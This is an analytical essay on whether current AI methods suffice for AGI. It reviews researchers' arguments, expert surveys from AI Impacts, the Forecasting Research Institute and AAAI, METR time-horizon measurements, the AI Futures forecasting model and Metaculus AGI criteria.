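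Yann LeCun's main evidence is what machines still can't do. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he pointed out in July 2026 that there were no domestic robots and no cars that could drive themselves anywhere in any conditions (Level 5). According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he acknowledged in October that language models do very well in programming and mathematics, but attributed this to the predictable sequences in those fields. He therefore wouldn't regard the year's mathematical proofs as evidence against him.

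Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* also reports LeCun's argument that text isn't enough, which compares the amount of data a large model learns from with the amount a child sees. A large model may learn from 20 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with roughly two megabytes a second reaching the brain from the eyes. That comes to about 115 terabytes, though the article gives it as nearly 100.

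This calculation, which gives the child more data than the model, is less convincing than it looks. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so a terabyte of visual data may contain much less new information than a terabyte of text. Children who are blind from birth also grow up to be intelligent without any of this data. The calculation conflicts with the claim that people learn from little data, unless that claim counts only words while the calculation counts vision. A four-year-old has heard perhaps 30 million words, less than a hundred-thousandth of the model's text.

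A stronger argument, from Dupoux and colleagues, is that a system that only observes has trouble telling causes from correlations. For example, a barometer's needle falls before a storm, but someone who can push the needle down immediately finds out that doing so doesn't bring rain.

In the Sutton interview, Patel replied that predicting trillions of tokens of human text must require a good model of the world. Sutton disagreed, saying that a language model predicts what people would say, not what would happen. In 2026 he went further, saying that no AI system had both learned a model and planned with it, though he conceded that people might find counterexamples. Javed narrowed the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions.

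GPT-6 Astra worked out how unfamiliar games behaved and used what it had learned to plan, which is hard to reconcile with Sutton's broader claim. This doesn't refute LeCun's claim about the physical world, because a small grid has no friction, no worn-out motors and few surprises. LeCun's own approach has had some success in the physical world. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025 while he still worked at the company, learned from over a million hours of video and 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and place unfamiliar objects, and succeeded 65% to 80% of the time. This is promising, but these tasks are much simpler than clearing up a kitchen.

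### Goals and new concepts

Sutton considers having a goal the essence of intelligence. He doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal, because the prediction doesn't affect which token comes next. Patel objected that developers now use reinforcement learning to give models the goal of solving hard mathematics problems. Sutton accepted that such a model has a goal in some sense, but said that mathematics is a special case because a system can calculate the consequences of a step without having to discover them by acting in the world.

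That answer has become weaker, since the ARC games don't state their goals and a model has to work them out by playing, though a designer still set those goals. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' research experiments had more freedom, but they gave up on good questions and settled for weak papers. In the work on the Riemann Hypothesis, a mathematician chose the target and the first ideas to combine.

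Javed says current systems totally lack the ability to form new abstractions, learn how the world behaves in terms of them and plan with them. Inventing a concept is a different ability from choosing a goal. Javed gives the example of elite athletes, who often have their own odd names for particular movements, or recognise a movement without having a name for it. They came up with these categories themselves and kept them because they were useful.

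Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sets a higher standard. He proposed the general relativity test, and he has often asked whether AI could invent a game as good as Go, rather than only find a brilliant move in it. In 2016 his company's AlphaGo played a famous move that experts at first thought was a mistake, but people had invented the game and decided what winning meant.

The phrase "totally missing" now seems too strong. Astra invented a notation for the mechanisms in each game, and Claude suggested the length of the chain of operations in the Riemann proof. These inventions are small compared with relativity or Go, and each served a purpose that someone else had set. But both involved building a useful abstraction during a task, which is what Javed asks for. A model proposing a new field of study that experts then chose to work in would be better evidence for the larger kind of invention,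 but no model has done this yet.

### Reasoning that fails unpredictably

In August 2025, Hassabis called inconsistency a major obstacle to AGI, because models that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad still made mistakes in school mathematics. Sutskever describes a model that fixes a bug in a program but introduces another. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologises and brings back the first.

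Some of these errors are random, and taking the majority answer from several attempts helps with those. If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three attempts will be right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). But if the model misunderstands the question in the same way every time, all three attempts will be wrong.

Karpathy ran into the second kind of error while building nanochat, a small chatbot with an unusual design. He had written his own code to coordinate eight graphics chips, but the models had been trained on so much ordinary code that they kept trying to replace his with the standard component most programmers use. In October 2025 he said that models were of little use for this work, but by January 2026 he reported that agents were writing about 80% of his code. He didn't claim that they could now retain what he taught them.

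The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are unreliable outside their training. R&D World reports that in an October 2025 lecture he called for hybrid systems made of specialised parts, because he thinks the mind works that way too. He prefers a kind of hybrid called neurosymbolic AI, in which a neural network handles messy inputs and explicit rules or programs handle the logic. To add 58,213 and 17,949, the network would recognise the digits and pass them to an ordinary calculator, which gives 76,162 every time.

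In that sense, many leading systems are already hybrids. Claude wrote the Riemann proof and Lean checked it, and Astra wrote a program to solve a maze. In July 2025, Marcus himself argued that models that run code had accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI. He is partly right, since such tools make some reasoning much more dependable. But earlier supporters of symbolic AI had expected developers to build in the rules by hand, and developers have mostly instead trained a general neural network that decides when to write a program and what it should do.

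A checker also can't help when nobody can state the rules. For example, a calculator will add two numbers correctly even if the user wanted the difference. Judging by the complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra in late 2026, misunderstandings of this kind are now a bigger problem than logical errors.

### Whether anything new is needed

Some researchers and executives think the missing abilities require no new principle. They think longer prompts and external notes can serve as a model's memory, reinforcement learning can give it goals and better judgement, and more training will make it more reliable. Greg Brockman of OpenAI holds a strong version of this view. According to R&D World, he predicted in spring 2026 that a single kind of model would soon handle almost any intellectual task on a computer, though its abilities would still be uneven. In February, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that the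 lack of continual learning might not be a barrier, because broad training and longer prompts might provide enough of the same benefits.

Others expect the missing abilities to emerge from language models. In-context learning appeared without being programmed, because it helped models predict text. Patel has suggested that developers could reward a model for doing well over many sessions, so that it learns to save what matters. Web Directions' *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* summarises another of his ideas, in which a model treats updating its own weights as a tool to use when needed. Karpathy wasn't convinced that such learning would emerge by itself, because a model begins each session with nothing in its prompt.

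Sutton bases his objection on the history of AI, in which he says researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get attached to it and then lose to those who rely on learning and computation. Patel answered him on the Dwarkesh Podcast by comparing human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but still helped civilisation progress. Patel expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors that learn the way Sutton wants.

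The two sides have also moved closer together. In 2025 Sutton called language a small veneer on the surface of intelligence, but in 2026 he put its share of intelligence at 20% or a quarter. Javed now accepts training a model on any amount of text, provided that it can keep learning afterwards. The events of 2026 support Brockman and Amodei's view of tasks that last hours or days, but provide little evidence about jobs that last months, where notes must hold more information.

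How much these missing abilities matter depends on the definition of AGI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat reliability as part of general intelligence, and a system probably could not match people at most tasks without it. Most definitions also require the ability to learn and retain new skills. Hendrycks and colleagues would not accept notes as a substitute for memory, but the definition in OpenAI's charter depends only on results. Under that definition, the claims model's frozen weights would not matter if the model and its notebook did the job better than the employee.

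Sutskever would change the definition of AGI. He points out that if the term means a mind that can already do every job, a human isn't an AGI either. He would rather build a system like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but can learn any profession, which by definition requires continual learning.

Several definitions of general intelligence leave out most physical skills, so a system could meet them without being able to drive a car or clear a table, although LeCun would not call such a system's intelligence human-level. Definitions that require matching people's abilities also don't require a machine to consolidate memories during sleep, have anything like emotions or have seen as much as a four-year-old has. These things matter only if machines have to become intelligent the way humans do.

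## Surveys of experts

Surveys can show how common the views of Sutton, LeCun and Brockman are among the thousands of other people who do AI research. A majority can still be wrong, and the answers depend a lot on how the question is worded.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It writes to everyone who published at certain leading venues in a given year, so it doesn't have to decide who counts as an expert. In the first round, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), it contacted 1,634 authors from two conferences and 352 replied. Since 2023 it has used five conferences and a journal, with about 20,000 people on its list.

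The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts says will exist when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This includes physical tasks, so a system that could prove theorems but not repair a sink would not qualify.

AI Impacts asks for dates in two ways, which it calls framings. Some respondents get a probability, such as 50%, and name the year by which a milestone will have that chance of being feasible. Others get a year and estimate the chance that the milestone will be feasible by then. AI Impacts turns each person's answers into a curve showing that chance for each year, then averages the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, so few respondents may have named that year.

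In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the average forecast gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date was about 2060. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which probably explains much of the change, though AI Impacts also expanded the survey from researchers at two publication venues to researchers at six.

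AI Impacts sent out the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The 50% date for the milestone had moved to 2042, about 18 years away at the end of 2024, compared with about 45 years away in 2016.

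### All tasks or all occupations

Some respondents are asked about occupations instead of tasks. They estimate when "full automation of labor" will be feasible, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, respondents are instructed to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore any advantage that comes purely from being human, as with a jury member.

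In every round, experts' answers for when machines will beat people at every task and when machines will be able to do every job have been decades apart. The two dates ought to be close together, because jobs are made up of tasks. A surgeon's job, for example, consists of tasks such as reading scans, making incisions and deciding when to stop, so machines that beat people at every task could also do the surgeon's job.

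| Survey round | Respondents | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts assigns its questions to respondents at random, so the two groups should hold similar opinions. In 2023, 774 people answered the question about occupations, too many for chance to explain a gap of 69 years. The difference must come from the questions themselves.

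Respondents probably give later dates for "all occupations" than for "every task" partly because of the questions they answer just beforehand. Before giving a date for all occupations, they have to estimate when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that will be among the last to go. Suppose a respondent expects machines to be able to replace truck drivers by 2035 and surgeons by 2060, then thinks of psychotherapists and settles on 2120. She can't consistently give a date before 2120 for all occupations. If she had been asked about "every task" without this preparation, she might have pictured a fairly typical task and said 2050.

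80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may imagine people continuing to work in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even when machines are better at everything, which would mean they had overlooked the instruction about jury members. It also suggests that they may not be thinking carefully. The wording could matter too, since "task" sounds like something on a benchmark, while "occupation" brings to mind responsibility, difficult customers and the unwritten parts of a job. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, agents handled the engineering but misjudged the research, which shows why someone might expect a large gap between the two.

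The researchers who run the survey say they don't know why the gap is so large. They could test the first explanation by asking respondents about the same four occupations, and asking them for the same hard case, before the question about tasks. If respondents then gave a much later date for all tasks, those earlier questions would be the cause of the gap.

Taken literally, the 2023 answers describe a very strange future in which machines become better than people at everything, including AI research, but for about 70 years there is still some job they can't do. Zvi points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that this would mean effectively leaving the ability unused for several generations. It is more plausible that respondents have no settled view of either date and work one out from whatever the question brings to mind.

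AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the data by pooling the two questions, and recommends quoting a range instead of a single year. In the pooled results, researchers gave full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range is a fairer summary than "2047" because it shows how unsure they were. But pooling doesn't resolve the contradiction, and the result depends on giving the two questions equal weight.

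### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks. Another 58 members were superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting events. More than half of the experts were economists or policy researchers, whereas everyone in the AI Impacts surveys had published AI research.

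The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's views on AGI, collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A system that was better than nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants but only an average editor would not qualify.

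The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median estimate of the year was 2050. Superforecasters also gave a median chance of 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The 50% chance of AGI by 2050 applies only if the panel agrees on AGI at some point this century, which has an 80% chance of happening. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same calculation works for the experts' other dates.

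| By | Chance, assuming agreement before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must reach 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. This is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is around 2057. For superforecasters, the overall chance by 2047 is also about 40%.

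These figures are only rough, because the 80% and the 2050 are both medians across many people, and multiplying two medians doesn't have to give the median of the products. Here are three invented experts:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if it comes | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

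The shortcut gives 40%, but the median of the three experts' actual estimates is 27%. The figures differ because expert C doubts that AGI will come at all but thinks that if it does, it will come soon. The shortcut would have worked well if the experts who were most confident that AGI would come had also expected it earliest. Calculating the true median requires both answers from each expert.

The experts were also predicting what a panel will say, which isn't quite the same as predicting what will exist. The institute once misreported a similar forecast. Its panelists had estimated how many of their colleagues would judge in 2030 that AI had made "rapid" progress, and the average answer was 23%. The institute's report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after a critic called titotal helped draw attention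 to the mistake. An expert could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", so the figure is a predicted share of the panel rather than a probability.

The AGI question asks for a probability, so it avoids that problem, but the answer still depends on how future panelists will apply the definition. Philosophers and computer scientists disagreed in 2026 about whether AGI had already arrived, though the institute's definition is much more precise than the ones they were debating.

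The panel's dates look odd next to those from AI Impacts. The AI Impacts respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do "every task", including physical ones, more cheaply than people by 2042. That is about 15 years before the panel's unconditional median, even though the institute's definition is in most ways a lower standard and the panel answered more than a year later, after a lot of progress. Differences in who answered could explain part of the gap, but the occupations question shows that wording alone can move the date by more than 50 years, and the institute's definition is also about occupations.

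### Whether current methods are enough

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) says that AAAI's outgoing president, Francesca Rossi, led the report, which covers 17 topics. For the report, 475 people answered a survey. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of them were academics and 19% worked for companies.

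In the AAAI (2025) survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported this as a judgment about scaling up large language models. The question covered all current approaches, so the respondents were more pessimistic than the headline suggested.

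The wording is also vague about what counts as scaling up. Suppose a developer takes a language model from early 2025, trains it with ten times as much reinforcement learning, lets it keep its earlier reasoning and gives it a notebook. Respondents might disagree about whether that is scaling up or a new approach. The question had no date either, so someone who expected a new idea within two years and someone who expected one in 2090 could both answer "very unlikely".

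The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the AAAI panel identified many of the same gaps as Sutton and LeCun, including continual learning and an understanding of the physical world, and also named long-term planning. Progress in games and mathematics has since made planning look like much less of a problem. Much of that progress came from training by reward and better use of memory during a task, both of which existed in some form when the respondents answered. The majority's doubts therefore have less support, but they haven't been refuted, because no system yet meets a demanding definition of AGI.

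A newer poll suggests opinion may have shifted. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that in early October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether reaching AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. About 52% said yes, 19% said current methods were enough and 26% said they might be. With a sample this small, each figure could be off by about ten percentage points even if the sample was random. AAAI also asked a different question, so the drop from 76% to 52% is only suggestive.

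The same poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. By that definition, 22% of respondents said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and another 19% in three to five. Together these groups make up 66% of the sample. Since 52% said a breakthrough is necessary, and the two figures add up to 118%, at least 18% must have said both that a breakthrough is necessary and that AGI is here or no more than five years away. Treating the AAAI result as a forecast that AGI is far off is therefore a mistake.

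### Who answers

With a response rate of 10%, the results could be heavily biased. If people who expect AGI soon are more likely to respond, the average predicted date will be too early. One commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, had a similar worry about the questions on risk, suspecting that researchers with little concern about AI had never opened the survey.

Grace replies in detail in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which is mostly about the 2023 round. The response rate that year was 15%, compared with the roughly 10% typical of surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents were paid. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few quit because they disliked the questions. Respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance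 of human extinction or something similarly bad, 5%, as everyone else.

That is good evidence that activists didn't produce the survey's results on risk. It is weaker evidence about the dates, because someone can expect AGI soon without being worried about it. The most relevant check on the dates is where people studied. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia responded at 84% of the base rate and expected human-level machines earlier than others did, so a perfectly representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date.

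Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences that AI Impacts draws on. Portfolio notes that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much less progress than those companies' leaders do. If staff agree with their leaders, underrepresenting them also makes the surveyed date too late. But staff have a financial interest in AGI arriving soon, and their work on the newest models doesn't make them neutral judges of those models.

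### Whether experts in AI can forecast it

AI researchers are not necessarily good at predicting AI progress. As 80,000 Hours points out, someone can publish papers by specialising in one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, so there is no way to know whose probabilities to trust. Superforecasters have a track record, but mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two.

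Some of LEAP's nearer-term forecasts already look too cautious. In April 2026, LEAP began a survey that included a forecast of the longest software task the best model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The figure was then 1.5 hours, according to METR, a research organisation that measures this. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's median year-end forecast of 3 hours. The median expert also didn't expect models to reach eight hours until 2030, although that would take fewer than one and a half doublings from the Mythos result.

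The Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions that include the Riemann Hypothesis, are another example. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to, by 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the median as 60%, but a quarter of the experts said 30% or less and another quarter said 81% or more. If the median expert thought the event was equally likely in each remaining year, they would have given it only about a 7% chance of happening by November 2026, when Alpöge and Claude produced their proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't accepted the proof yet, so the question may not be formally settled, but it is hard to deny that an AI substantially helped.

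Both forecasts were too late, but two forecasts aren't a fair sample of everything the panel has predicted, and people notice surprising successes more than quiet failures. The errors also don't prove that the panel's AGI dates are too late, because the institute's definition requires excellence in every non-physical occupation, and progress on software tasks and theorems could be much faster than progress in, say, social work.

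The panel's views changed only a little between summer 2025 and spring 2026. Both times, members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

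Much of the year's most surprising progress came after that second survey. The AI Impacts figures are older still, because the survey was conducted in December 2024 and published 21 months later. Respondents answered when OpenAI's o3 was new and before GPT-5 existed. Their 50% date was five years earlier than in the previous round, held 14 months before, and it may well have moved again since. The 2042 figure is useful as a record of what researchers thought at the end of 2024, but not as the current expert view.

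## Forecasting models, prediction platforms and named predictions

Most people who answer a survey about AGI give a date based on general impressions. Forecasting models instead extend a measured trend, such as the length of task that AI can finish, which makes their assumptions easier to inspect. But a trend in test results is evidence of how well AI will do jobs only if skill on the tests carries over to those jobs.

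### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely used trend is in models' 50% time horizons, measured by the research organisation METR. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model itself usually works several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

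METR first pays professionals to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. A model then tries each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for a task, p is the model's chance of completing it and b controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. For p to be 80%, (t/h)ᵇ has to be 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4 to the power of 1/b.

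A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. On the same curve, its 90% horizon would be about 7 minutes.

Random slips alone don't explain such a large gap. If Claude had the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. Tasks of the same length must also differ in kind. METR found that among tasks about as long as GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

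METR can tell where the curve crosses 50% only if a model fails some tasks and completes others. The longest tasks in its original set took people about 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, and METR's estimate of 12 hours for the model came with a range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

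### From two days to a month

A model with a horizon of 16 hours would need about 3.4 doublings, or log₂(167/16), to reach a working month of 167 hours. METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024.

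| Doubling time | Time to reach a working month | Date, counting from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | March 2027 |
| 4 months | 14 months | June 2027 |
| 7 months | 24 months | April 2028 |

METR published results from a new set of tasks on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. A working month is about two doublings from a 40-hour week, so at that pace a model would be able to finish month-long tasks about seven months after Astra's release, in April 2027.

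The arithmetic assumes that month-long tasks differ from week-long ones only in length. METR's main tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other differences from real work: the tasks involve no other people or agents, seldom limit resources and rarely penalize mistakes. He also thinks that METR timed too few people and that they were unrepresentative. METR acknowledges most of the differences between its tasks and real work. It compares its human times to those of a new hire, who would be slower than someone familiar with the project, and it expects horizons across the economy to vary by several orders of magnitude.

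In one of the open-ended tasks in the November results, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

### Real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* presents data on the work of the company's own researchers. It estimates that agents completed tasks without help much more often in October 2026 than in March, but were still far from completing half of week-long tasks this way.

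| Human time for the task | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

The technologist Ramez Naam thinks figures like these discredit the famous charts. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon for real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for vague or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Extending METR's trend to the newest models gives figures 33 and 41 times as long. Naam accepts that part of the gap, possibly up to a factor of ten, comes from METR's timing of people who were new to a project, but he argues that the gap is growing.

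Whether agents' time horizon on research tasks is growing depends on the success rate. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's figures gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 133 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These are rough estimates, because each curve is fitted to only two points and the 80% figures are extrapolated well beyond them. They still suggest that both sides are partly right, because agents are quickly getting better at long research tasks that they sometimes complete, but the length of task a researcher can hand over with confidence has hardly changed.

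### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, publishes the most detailed forecasting model. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. As of August 2026, the model had three ways of estimating when this milestone will be reached.

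The original method extends METR's time horizons. Nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs, and people disagree about whether each doubling will come faster than the one before. That disagreement matters a lot because if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

The group prefers a second method, which uses coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes software engineers. In its simplest version,

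U(t) = 1 + (U₀ − 1) · 2^(t/d)

where U₀ is the uplift today, t is the number of months from now and d is the time it takes for the part above 1 to double. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, estimated in August that uplift was 2, that d was five months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

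Nobody knows today's uplift very well. Anthropic's employees estimated it at 4 on average in an April survey, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR measured only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study, but thought this was too low because people who rely on AI were less willing to take part.

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Months until an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 months | 33 |
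| 2 | 5 months | 21 |
| 4 | 3.6 months | 10 |

The third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, so it is a less direct measure of coding ability.

Kokotajlo found it somewhat reassuring that all three methods gave similar dates. Readers have less reason to be reassured, because the same few people chose the inputs to all three and already had a view of the answer. They acknowledge that their view could have biased their choices, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

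The forecast then moved much earlier in less than three months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote on 10 November that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland's group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

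These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The group wants companies to slow it substantially, so the forecasts don't cover what will happen if companies take its advice.

### How strong the feedback is

The main reason for the revision was a METR report on Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic's internal capability index had risen about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 points a year after that, or 1.9 times as fast. METR's 95% range for this ratio was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about test difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

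METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI's share of that increase alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of their 2027 scenario.

The evidence behind that guess is hard to check. METR concluded that faster growth in computing power for training couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of the report omits the supporting details. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Most of the tests in Anthropic's index have clear, checkable goals, so a faster rise in the index doesn't mean every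 kind of research has sped up equally.

Even if AI already speeds up research, progress may not keep accelerating, because later improvements may be harder to find. Suppose the next improvement needs twice as much research as the last. It will take two-thirds as long as the last one did if AI has made research three times as fast in the meantime, but a third longer if AI has made research only 1.5 times as fast.

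METR has tried to measure this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each further 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. METR gave six models a budget of up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 improved the time by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. Even compared with the best model, human labour was better value once the budget passed about $3,300.

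This is evidence against a strong feedback loop in the models of mid-2026, at least on a problem that people had already worked on extensively. It also shows rapid improvement, since the older models had contributed nothing. The test provides little evidence about late 2026, and METR should repeat it with the models that Anthropic uses internally.

### What the Metaculus questions ask

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast future events, and people often quote its median dates for AGI. For each of its two main AGI questions, volunteers predict when a single system that meets all four of the question's requirements will first be "devised, tested, and publicly announced".

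| Requirement | "Weakly general AI" | "General AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test in text | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound |
| Knowledge or language | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | 90% on average on a broad test of academic subjects, and at least 75% in each |
| Technical skill | A good score on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam | 90% on programming problems of the kind used in job interviews |
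| Action | Explore every room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from its instructions |

Forecasters need requirements like these because people would otherwise argue about whether a prediction of "human-level intelligence" had come true. But a system could pass all four tests in either column and still be unable to do most jobs. An AI could also automate most office work while the second question stayed open, because nobody had given it robot hands good enough for the model car.

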